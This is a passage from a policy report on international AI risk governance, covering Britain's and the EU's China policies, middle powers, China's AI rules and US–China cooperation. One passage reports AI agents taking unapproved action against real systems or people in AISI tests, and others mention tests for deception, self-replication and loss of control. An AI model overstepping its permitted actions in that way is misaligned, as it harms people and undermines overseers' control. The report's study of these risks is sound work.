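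Truss's prediction is hard to test, because the declaration acknowledged the dangers and promised further discussion but contained almost nothing that China could break. It did help keep some Chinese participation going. China nominated an expert to the panel advising on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Britain commissioned at the summit. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to promise limits on the risks they would accept from their models. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, is the company that delayed GLM-5.3 in 2026.

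The promise may have had little to do with the delay. Z.AI had commercial and domestic reasons to be careful, and the safeguards it added were easy to get around. Still, Britain gave up very little by inviting China, and the invitation probably achieved more than two years of exclusion would have. The only Chinese company that made the promise in Seoul was also the first known to publicly delay a model on safety grounds.

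Britain then became less enthusiastic about these summits. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but Britain and the United States refused. British officials complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Later that month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### Britain since 2025

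The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised to cooperate with China where it could, compete where it needed to and challenge where it must. In *The Foreign Secretary's Mansion House Speech 2025*, Lammy (2025) put technology at the centre of foreign policy, saying that "technology is power" and citing DeepSeek as proof of China's strength in AI. He expected Britain to deal with the threats and opportunities of Chinese technology for generations.

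Twelve days after the speech, Lammy reported to Parliament on an audit of Britain's whole relationship with China. The government kept most of the audit secret. He told MPs that it had found threats ranging from espionage to the repression of Hong Kong activists abroad, but that China was too powerful for Britain to refuse to engage with it. The National Security Strategy published the same day treated AI mainly as a field in which Britain needed its own capabilities. In January 2026 Keir Starmer became the first British prime minister in eight years to visit Beijing.

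Some MPs think the British government still lacks a usable China policy. The first chapter of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026) is titled "The Government has no operational China framework". The committee proposed sorting trade with China into red, amber and green zones, with the red zone covering capabilities that Britain and its allies must control. *Labour's stance on China prioritises 'politeness over security'* (Alencar, 2026) reports that the MPs also wanted the government to prevent sensitive information from being shared with China. The criticism came partly from the government's own party, since a Labour MP chairs the committee and seven of its eleven members are Labour.

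Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, published its annual review the day after the committee's report came out. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports the agency's warning that an AI-enabled ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure is likely by 2028. The NCSC also expected China to be using AI routinely for hacking by then, and called the country the "most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge facing the UK".

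Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded that the accusations would damage Britain's "credibility in global cooperation on AI safety governance" (Global Times, *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*, 2026). A government that puts security first will often have to make such accusations against China. The NCSC could hardly withhold a warning from British hospitals and power companies to keep a dialogue pleasant, so Britain's diplomats have to work with a partner that its cyber agency publicly accuses.

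Britain is similarly cautious about its own computers. The Foreign Office said in a written answer in December 2026 that it does not offer staff Chinese open-weight models on its cloud platforms (UK Parliament, *China*, 2026). An MP had asked more broadly whether the department uses any such model. The answer might not cover a Chinese model inside a supplier's product, like the one in Anysphere's Cursor.

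No British ministry handles both China and AI. The Foreign Office leads on China, and the science and technology department organised the Bletchley summit. By late 2026 the government had put innovation and science in the same department as business and trade. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package to spread AI across the country, help British AI companies grow and protect the public from threats. AI is a higher economic priority than it was in 2023, and cooperation with China on its risks is one of the government's many tasks.

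Some people on both sides still want that cooperation. Liu's *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first* (2026), published in a Hong Kong newspaper, argues that the two countries could combine their strengths to make AI safer and more inclusive. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends using the presidency to seek global protections against loss of control of AI, but warns that this needs both the United States and China.

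### The European Union

In March 2019 the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief described China as a partner for cooperation and negotiation, an economic competitor and a "systemic rival" promoting a different model of government. They meant that China was all three at once, in different areas of policy. The EU still uses this description, and all three parts apply to AI.

European and Chinese officials discussed AI as partners at a digital dialogue in Beijing in September 2023. The EU acted as a competitor in February 2025, when it announced that it aimed to mobilise €200 billion of AI investment, though it had American companies in mind at least as much as Chinese ones. It showed its concern about China as a rival in October 2023, when the Commission listed AI, advanced chips, quantum technology and biotechnology as the four technologies most likely to raise immediate security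 risks.

The formula is easy for 27 governments to accept because it does not specify what they should do when the roles conflict. The Commission can propose a common position, but national governments make most security decisions and grant export licences. The Dutch government, for example, decides whether ASML may export its machines to China. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app, while most other member states left it available.

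The EU's main contribution on AI risk is the AI Act of 2024, which does not mention China but applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, whatever their nationality. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises them and, since August 2026, has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, the EU can therefore require safety measures from a Chinese company without Beijing's agreement.

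Whether a Chinese developer complies with the European rules depends in practice on how it makes its money. If it sells €40 million of access to its model in Europe each year, and compliance would cost €10 million, it will probably comply. If Europeans instead download the model and run it on their own servers, the developer has no European sales to lose. The AI Office could still fine it, but would have difficulty collecting the money from a company with no European assets. The EU would be left regulating the European businesses that use the model, and criminals using it would ignore the rules.

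### Singapore, Canada and Australia

Singapore avoids labelling China and tries to stay useful to both China and the United States. Its digital ministry leads on AI, and its national strategy presents the technology as a public good. Singapore has matched its AI testing framework to American guidelines and holds a regular digital policy dialogue with China. In late 2025 its national AI programme adopted Alibaba's Qwen as the basis for a model for South-East Asian languages, earlier versions of which used a model from the American company Meta.

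In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The result was the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. It identified topics, such as ways to measure risk, on which competitors might want to work together because the results would help everyone. Singapore stays on good terms with both the United States and China while still taking each country's rules seriously. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

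Canada has changed its approach to China. Its Indo-Pacific Strategy of November 2022 called China "an increasingly disruptive global power" and proposed cooperation on climate, biodiversity, health and nuclear non-proliferation. It also left out AI, which is less surprising because it was published three days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Canada has since appointed a minister for AI. After American tariffs damaged relations with Washington, Prime Minister Mark Carney went to Beijing in January 2026 and agreed to admit some Chinese electric cars in return for lower Chinese duties on Canadian farm products. Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a deal with China.

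On AI, Carney has looked to like-minded democracies rather than China. In a speech at Davos the same month, he said Canada was working with them so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud computing companies.

Australia is closest to the American position on security. It kept Huawei out of its 5G network in 2018, before most other countries did, and it works on military AI with Britain and the United States under the AUKUS pact. In February 2025 it banned DeepSeek from government devices on the advice of its security agencies. The government insisted it based the decision on risk, not the product's country of origin. It also says it will cooperate with China where it can and disagree where it must. Its industry department leads on civilian AI and has set up an AI safety institute.

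The table compares the governments' answers to the four questions.

| Government | What it calls China | Where AI mainly appears | Who leads on AI | When security and cooperation conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | The only competitor able and willing to reshape the world order | Defence and industry | White House and Commerce | Keeps its principles, but asks China not to let disputes block joint work |
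| United States, 2025–26 | Near-peer, mainly in economic terms | Economy, exports and defence | White House and Commerce | Keeps trade to non-sensitive areas, with exceptions the president can negotiate |
| Britain, 2023 | Epoch-defining and systemic challenge | Economy and standards, then global risk at Bletchley | Science and technology department | Security comes first |
| Britain, 2026 | Both a threat and an opportunity | Economy and security | Shared, with a large Treasury role | Security comes first, while talks continue |
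| European Union | Partner, competitor and systemic rival | Market regulation and economic security | European Commission | No fixed rule; member states often decide |
| Singapore | No label | Economy and public good | Digital ministry | Deals with both sides and enforces its own laws |
| Canada | Disruptive power in 2022, trading partner since January 2026 | Economy and independence from larger powers | AI minister | Unsettled |
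| Australia | No single label | Economy, with a separate defence role | Industry department | Security comes first |

The governments differ more in how they describe China than in how they deal with it. The United States, Britain and Australia all restrict sensitive technology while still talking to Beijing. The larger difference is between the United States and smaller countries, which cannot count on being among the leaders in AI. Smaller countries therefore have more reason to want rules that apply to everyone, though they have less power to bring them about.

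### What middle powers can do

Middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China that have diplomatic or technical weight, have written a good deal about AI but imposed few obligations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, for provisions in four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous conduct and reporting incidents. Sixteen had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

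Sceptics say this weakness is structural. According to Schwab and colleagues, Anton Leicht thinks that middle powers cannot constrain frontier developers through domestic law, and that no international agreement can bind an American government determined to control its own AI industry. Because they lack leading AI companies, they also suffer the disruption while receiving few of the gains. He recommends that they focus on how people use AI within their borders. A Chatham House paper that Schwab and colleagues cite is nearly as pessimistic. It expects meaningful global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where there are existing institutions to build on.

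Middle powers have had some success at bringing China and the United States together. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration and endorsed a statement at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. But these texts were voluntary, and a host that wants both signatures has a strong incentive to keep the wording weak. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement even though it was not very demanding.

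Testing is probably the most useful contribution middle powers can make. Britain's AISI has expertise that few governments can match. In July 2026 it recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unapproved action against real systems or people, in ten runs of its own tests. It needs a company's permission to examine a closed American model before release, but anyone can examine a Chinese open-weight model once it is public. Middle powers can therefore check Chinese developers' claims without Beijing's consent, though they usually cannot act on the results. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to do so.

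Researchers disagree about how much standards written by one country or bloc influence companies elsewhere. Companies that changed their data systems to satisfy European privacy law often applied the changes worldwide, because running two systems was expensive. One argument that Schwab and colleagues review is that AI will be different, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and write more paperwork for Europe. The counterargument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market costs too much. That seems right for the companies that signed the code. But the first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese companies, so Europe's standards have so far influenced American AI developers more than Chinese ones.

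Countries have long carried messages between rivals, which matters most when the rivals are not speaking. Pakistan passed notes between Washington and Beijing before Richard Nixon's opening to China in 1972. Lammy was proud that American and Chinese officials had come to London for talks, but both governments can now contact each other directly about AI. A go-between would be more valuable if they stopped talking, as they did on climate in 2022. It would also need the trust of both sides. Blavatnik School of Government's *China as a “near-peer”* points out that many countries in the Indo-Pacific rely on America for security and on China for prosperity. This gives them good reasons to want to act as go-betweens, but also exposes them to pressure from both.

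Schwab and colleagues accept that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that restrain frontier companies. They reply to the sceptics that these countries can still develop the practical tools an agreement would need, such as common definitions and ways to report incidents, and can fill many gaps in their own laws before the large powers agree on anything. If the Chatham House paper is right that coordination will come only after a crisis, the case for having the institutions ready is stronger.

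Whether such machinery could change what Washington and Beijing do depends on which game they are in. In the earlier stag hunt, the United States should hold back only if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. If tests by a country that both sides trust raised American confidence that China would hold back from 40% to 60%, the value of holding back would rise from 1.2 to 1.8 and that of racing only from 1.4 to 1.6, so holding back would become the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing would still be better after the same rise in confidence, at 3.2 against 1.8. Middle powers can therefore help two governments that want to cooperate but doubt each other. They have little to offer a government that simply wants to win, and the American plan of 2025 reads as if the United States does.

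Middle powers would have more influence if they acted together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds growing interest in such coordination and recommends that Britain lead it. Britain has the group's best testing institute and an upcoming G20 presidency, but it is also one of America's closest intelligence partners, and China's foreign ministry is already questioning its credibility. Singapore would win Beijing's trust more easily, and the EU has a larger market. Dividing the work seems more promising than relying on a single leader. Singapore could host talks, Britain could test AI systems, and the EU could write rules that others can copy.

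## What the Chinese government says and does about AI risk

China's main policy statements on AI, unlike the American security strategies, describe it as a danger that all countries share. In the same statements, China objects to export controls and promises poorer countries access to the technology, so outsiders disagree about what Beijing wants most. China's rules for its own companies are better evidence of its priorities than its diplomacy is, because strict rules could slow an industry it is trying to build.

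### The 2023 initiative and the 2025 action plan

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit and a day after the United States tightened its export controls on AI chips. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for AI to remain under human control and for countries to act together against its misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. The ministry also asked "major countries" to be prudent with military AI.

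The ministry opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain and "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI. American chip controls and the alliances that support them fit these descriptions, though the ministry didn't name the United States. It said all countries should have equal rights to develop AI, and supported UN discussions on creating an international institution to govern it.

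The ministry published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) in July, three days after the Trump administration released its plan for winning the AI race. Only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety, and it proposes assessing risks, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. Most of the others concern computing infrastructure, data, open-source software and the use of AI in the economy. The plan also asks leading AI countries to help poorer ones, for example through joint laboratories and platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments. It sets no deadlines and no limits on what developers may build, so it contains little that China could violate.

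The plan calls the UN the "main channel" for this work and supports the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China has practical reasons to prefer the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council and developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly. China does not belong to the G7 or the OECD, where rich democracies wrote their own AI principles.

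The UN is also slow. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that the UN's current AI initiatives cannot produce binding law. If a government wants a say in the rules but no early limits on its own companies, it loses little by waiting for the UN.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would need China's cooperation. Chinese officials repeated Beijing's position, saying that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone and backing a UN-led framework, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

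### A new organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in July 2025. A year later, on the eve of the next conference, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Asia Times (2026) reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at the conference, but this apparently refers to the other 28 signatories of the WAICO agreement, not to 28 separate deals.

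By August WAICO had 37 members, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Vietnam and South Africa, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). No EU or G7 member had joined, nor had India, Singapore or Saudi Arabia.

The organisation covers only civilian AI. One of its four stated purposes is to address AI's risks jointly, but its work priorities are providing training and technology to developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN. Members can also coordinate their rules and technical standards, which could help Chinese standards spread.

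Its council will try to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and Magliveras warns that a three-member organisation could then act with one vote in favour. That would require a second member to attend and abstain, because if two members voted, both would have to vote in favour.

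China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). China was the first of the then 38 founding members to ratify it, and WAICO was not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), which is awkward for a government that calls the UN the main channel. UN secretary-general António Guterres nonetheless attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A UN body would have needed much wider agreement, and its headquarters might not have been in Shanghai.

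In a speech at the 2026 conference, President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years (Xi, *Full text*, 2026). If 100 countries shared these equally, each would get ten places a year. He also promised AI centres with six regional and international groups, including the African Union, and an AI weather warning system for 30 countries.

Xi devoted one of the speech's four main points to risk. He wanted laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, and later called for better measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum*, thinks this was his first known reference to loss of control of AI specifically, but doubts that he meant quite what Western safety researchers mean by it. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory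 journal counted preserving people's own judgement and power as part of human control.

### What Chinese companies have to do

China's fullest official guidance on weapons misuse and loss of control is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which companies don't have to follow. TC260, a technical standards committee, publishes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. The committee has issued a new version every September since 2024.

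The second version, from 2025, was a large step forward, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). This version warned that terrorists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommended that developers keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. It also recommended that people keep the final say at critical stages and have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations, to guard against losing control of AI.

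The 2025 framework was weaker on open-weight models. It acknowledged that they make it easier for criminals to train malicious models, but it proposed only better assessment of the security flaws that spread from a model to others built on it. Sheehan and Singer found this remedy unsatisfying. It also does nothing to stop a hacker from using a model that works as intended.

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on September 14, 2026. The preface describes AI that has begun to improve itself, and raises the question of whether people will still be able to predict and control the speed and direction of progress. But the framework's opening principle still makes promoting AI innovation the first priority.

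The central government used similar language in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, which warned about AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses and called for keeping weapon systems under human control. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it appears to be the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight the chemical risk.

The binding rules mostly deal with other things.

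| Measure | Date | Main subject | Binds companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI services | In force August 2023 | Content, data and registration of public services | Yes |
| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | In force September 2025 | Telling people what AI has made | Yes |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Network security | Yes, but its new AI clause mainly sets tasks for the state |
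| Regulation on AI companions | In force July 2026 | Emotional dependence and protection of children | Yes |
| First national standards on AI security | Published 2025 | Current harms | Mostly recommended |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Since 2024 | Nearly all risks, including weapons misuse and loss of control | No |
| Shanghai AI Lab's tests | Published 2025 | Extreme risks | No |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Launched February 2025 | Research and foreign exchanges | No |

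Under the generative AI measures, a company whose public chatbot could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register the chatbot before launching it. Sheehan and Singer conclude that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so they do little about a criminal abroad who downloads a Chinese model and runs it privately. None of the binding rules in the table appears to require a company, before publishing a model's weights, to check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

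China can turn guidance into standards quickly. TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after the first framework, and invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks ten days after the second. But the internet regulator has not rushed to issue new binding laws since its generative AI rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* also found no sign in the 2025 legislative plans of a hurry to pass a general AI law. In October 2026 legal experts were still circulating their own drafts of one.

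Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, has done some of the most serious work on extreme risks. In July 2025 it published tests of leading Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, and no model reached red. The lab can publish warnings, but it can't stop other developers from releasing a model.

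Those results are now old. In an August 2026 headline on its *AI Safety in China* page, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices for frontier models had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety from loss of control was stagnating.

The China AI Safety and Development Association has even less authority over companies. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It gives foreign institutes a Chinese contact, but it works mainly through its members and cannot demand access to a company's model.

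Practice is changing faster than the law. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and in October Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks. By then China had also introduced export controls on its own AI, though Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases. Such controls could serve to keep dangerous models from spreading or to keep valuable technology from leaking. In July, when Chinese officials were reportedly considering limits on foreign access, Arcesati could not tell which of these risks worried them more.

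### What Chinese specialists recommend

Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collects views that Chinese specialists published around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Concordia AI notes that these views are not official policy but help shape the debate.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" with the United States unrealistic. She recommends cooperating on narrow subjects in which both countries clearly share a danger, such as methods for testing models. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants Britain, France and Russia to join the understanding between China and the United States that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. He also wants China and the United States to develop it into detailed rules. He considers a complete ban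 on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses to forbid.

Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, writes that China would exchange information on incidents and testing as an equal, but would not accept "being folded passively" into rules defined by the United States. She also insists that global governance must include developing countries.

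Her view is in tension with an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. CICIR argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and influence to lead the world towards effective governance. It warns that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Given CICIR's affiliation, Chinese security officials may be reading arguments like these, but the essay doesn't prove that they believe them.

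Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. She founded the Tsinghua centre where Xiao and Sun work, so three of these five people belong to the same circle, whose members often meet foreign experts. Specialists who think that the dangers are exaggerated or that the talks are a trap are probably under-represented here.

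Xiao is close to the establishment but still criticises the government. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) faults Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions, and Beijing for publishing no clear agenda for the talks, so the United States has proposed many of the topics. She would start with misuse by non-state actors, where she sees the clearest opportunity for early agreement.

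### Is Beijing worried about the risks?

If Chinese leaders are worried about AI, we would expect them to act on the dangers at home, even where no foreigner is watching and the measures burden Chinese companies. Some evidence is consistent with this. Sheehan and Singer judge that the 2025 framework was mainly for Chinese officials and developers. TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. Xi also warned a Politburo study session in January 2026 about loss of control of new technologies, before he did so in public.

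According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), regulators published a draft regulation on AI companions in December 2025, finalized it in April 2026 and had it in force by July. Beijing can evidently introduce a rule in about seven months when it wants one. But a year after the 2025 framework warned of terrorists using AI to make weapons, companies still had no comparable legal duty to test for that risk.

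Frontier risks are harder to regulate than chatbots for children, and judging governments' concern by their rules would make Washington look unconcerned too. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes Scott Bessent as saying in May that American companies' cooperation with their government on AI safety had all been voluntary. Chinese leaders probably worry about the risks, but less than about falling behind. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says in DigiChina's forum that Chinese officials gave the safety of foundation models low priority while Chinese models lagged. If she is right, their concern should grow as those models improve.

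### Is it a way to loosen export controls?

If China mainly wanted chips, it would raise export controls whenever it discussed AI safety, and would lose interest in safety if it got nothing in return. It does raise export controls often. Its 2023 initiative opposed them without naming them, its officials objected to them at the Geneva talks in 2024, and Xi's 2026 speech criticised "overstretching the national security concept". *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University's AI governance centre, calls chips the most readily verifiable "test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times, lists technology access and easier export controls among the issues China "truly cares about".

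But China has not simply taken the chips on offer. By May 2026 the United States had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but late that month Nvidia had still delivered none. The American terms gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to be tested in the United States, and the testing made Chinese officials worry about tampering. China was also building up its own chip industry, which supplied more than 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025. The Fudan commentary argues that Beijing is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access.

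China's domestic safety work has also continued while the chip controls tightened. Export controls explain Beijing's complaints much better than they explain its interest in safety. The launch of the third version of the framework opened the 2026 national cybersecurity week, and the previous two versions also came out in September, so its release ten days before Xi was due in Washington is weak evidence that it was meant to impress the Americans.

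### Is it a bid to lead the developing world?

If China's aim is leadership, it can be expected to put most of its diplomatic effort into hosting institutions and providing help that other governments will notice, and to be wary of rules that would restrict its partners or itself. WAICO fits this pattern closely, as does an eight-part plan for AI cooperation that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, issued with other departments in July 2026. The plan's measures include support for open-source development and wider access to data and computing power, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

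China also offers other countries open-weight models. Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy researcher at the consultancy Trivium China, argues in DigiChina's forum that these models give Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. A ministry in Kenya or Laos can run one of them cheaply on its own computers, and its engineers will then learn Chinese tools. Strict limits on open weights would damage this policy, which may help explain why the official remedies for their misuse are so mild.

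China can seek influence and still take AI risks seriously. Lu thinks China needs to address shared dangers to be a credible leader, and a country that supplies AI to dozens of others would be blamed if that AI caused a disaster. WAICO's members may also have good reasons to join. Guterres told the conference that every nation needs a seat at the table, and few of these members had one when the leading AI countries wrote their rules. Schaefer finds this offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts at technology governance, but won't be convinced until a broader range of countries joins.

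Of the three explanations, the bid for leadership best explains where China has put its diplomatic effort. Concern about the risks best explains why its domestic guidance has become more detailed, and may become more important as Chinese models improve. China's bid for leadership suggests that other governments could gain more by giving it a visible part in writing safety rules than by offering it more chips on American terms. A legal duty to test open-weight models for dangerous abilities before release would be the best sign that Beijing's concern had begun to outweigh its ambitions, because it would limit the models China most wants other countries to use.

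## Whether cooperation can be kept apart from rivalry

Even if the Chinese government worried about AI risks, it might stop discussing them with the United States during a dispute over Taiwan, as it did with climate change in 2022. Governments can try to prevent such breaks through compartmentalisation, continuing to cooperate on one issue regardless of what happens on others. They can instead use linkage, making cooperation on one issue depend on concessions or conduct on another.

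### The case for each

The main reason to keep cooperation separate from rivalry is that rivals always have something to quarrel about. Suppose two countries have five serious disputes, each with an independent 15% chance of flaring up in a given year. If any flare-up halts work on a shared danger, that work has only a 44% chance of getting through the year uninterrupted.

Linking two issues allows bargains that would be impossible on either one alone. Suppose a rule on testing AI models would leave China 2 units worse off and the United States 4 better off, while looser chip controls would leave the United States 3 worse off and China 5 better off. If the issues were negotiated separately, China would refuse the rule and the United States would refuse to loosen the controls. If they agreed to both, the United States would end up 1 unit better off and China 3.

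The drawback of linking AI safety to other issues is that safety then depends on everything else the two governments argue about. Linkage also gives each side a reason to hold back steps it might have taken without getting anything in return. If China expects a concession for testing its models, for example, it may not start testing until it gets one.

Under Biden, Washington mostly wanted to keep shared dangers separate from the rivalry, a separation Beijing mostly did not want. The Carnegie Endowment study of his China policy finds that American officials saw contacts on military accidents and climate as a basic duty, whereas China often treated them as rewards for good behaviour. Nicholas Burns, then the American ambassador in Beijing, said that China "turns access on and off as punishment or reward" and that all his predecessors had found the same. The study relies heavily on American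 officials, so its account of China's reasoning is second-hand.

### The oasis and the desert

In September 2021 John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, went to Tianjin to negotiate with his Chinese counterpart. The Daily Star's *Climate co-op at risk over political tension* reports that the United States had long hoped to keep climate apart from disputes over trade, human rights and the origins of COVID-19. While in Tianjin, Kerry spoke by video link to Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. The ministry's account, in China Daily's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), notes that Kerry requested the conversation.

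American officials had called climate cooperation an "oasis" in the relationship. Wang replied that an oasis surrounded by desert would turn to desert too, "sooner or later" according to CGTN (2021), a Chinese state broadcaster, or "very soon" in the translation used by the German broadcaster DW. He wanted the United States to stop treating China as a threat and a rival, and said it was up to Washington to act next.

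Kerry answered that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon" (Stanway, 2021, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*). But he had little to bargain with, because his job covered only climate. In *Climate crisis*, a South China Morning Post column, Shi argued that China saw climate as part of a grand bargain and that Biden's refusal to trade concessions for progress left Kerry in an almost impossible position.

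Wang's warning came true eleven months later. On August 2, 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China fired missiles over the island, cut off military contacts and suspended talks with the United States on climate, drugs and trafficking.

The White House had tried hard to stop Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, senior officials and military officers briefed her on the danger, and the administration tried to persuade Taiwan to withdraw its invitation, but Biden would not overrule her. China therefore punished the administration for a visit that White House officials had tried to prevent. A president who wants to keep issues separate also has to worry about legislators he doesn't control.

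Biden and Xi agreed to new climate talks when they met in Bali that November. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country, and China froze contacts again. Kerry did not return to Beijing until July, when he told officials that climate was "a global issue, not a bilateral issue", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Tackling climate crisis requires new definition of China-US cooperation* (2023). In November 2023, at Sunnylands in California, China agreed for the first time to cover all greenhouse gases and every sector of its economy in its next climate targets. The Carnegie Endowment study calls the overall effect of this diplomacy quite modest, and the diplomacy ended when Trump returned to office in 2025.

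The suspension probably did little harm to the climate itself. The Canberra Times' *China warns on US climate cooperation* reported in 2021 that China had called cutting emissions vital to its domestic plans. China kept building solar farms and electric cars throughout the suspension, even though it had stopped seeking agreement.

Fifteen months passed between the suspension and the Sunnylands deal. A break that long would matter more for AI than for climate, because in 2026 a downloadable Chinese model took only about five months to come close to Claude Mythos Preview's skill at building cyberattacks. Officials could miss several such changes during the break.

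### A trade that worked

The Biden administration used linkage successfully once. It wanted China to act against the chemicals that drug makers turn into fentanyl, an opioid that was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. Chinese officials saw this as an American problem and needed to show their superiors that they had gained something in return for helping. The United States had blacklisted a Chinese police forensic institute in 2020 over repression in Xinjiang. In November 2023 it lifted those trade restrictions, and China resumed cooperation.

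Before agreeing, the White House asked intelligence analysts whether lifting the restrictions would affect human rights abuses. They said the change would be purely symbolic. The Carnegie Endowment study reports that the flow of chemicals then fell noticeably and that deaths slowed, though other causes may also have contributed.

The deal worked partly because the American concession was small and related to the problem, since the institute had a role in drug enforcement. But the United States made the concession partly to restart drug talks that China had suspended after Pelosi's visit, which may encourage China to suspend cooperation again.

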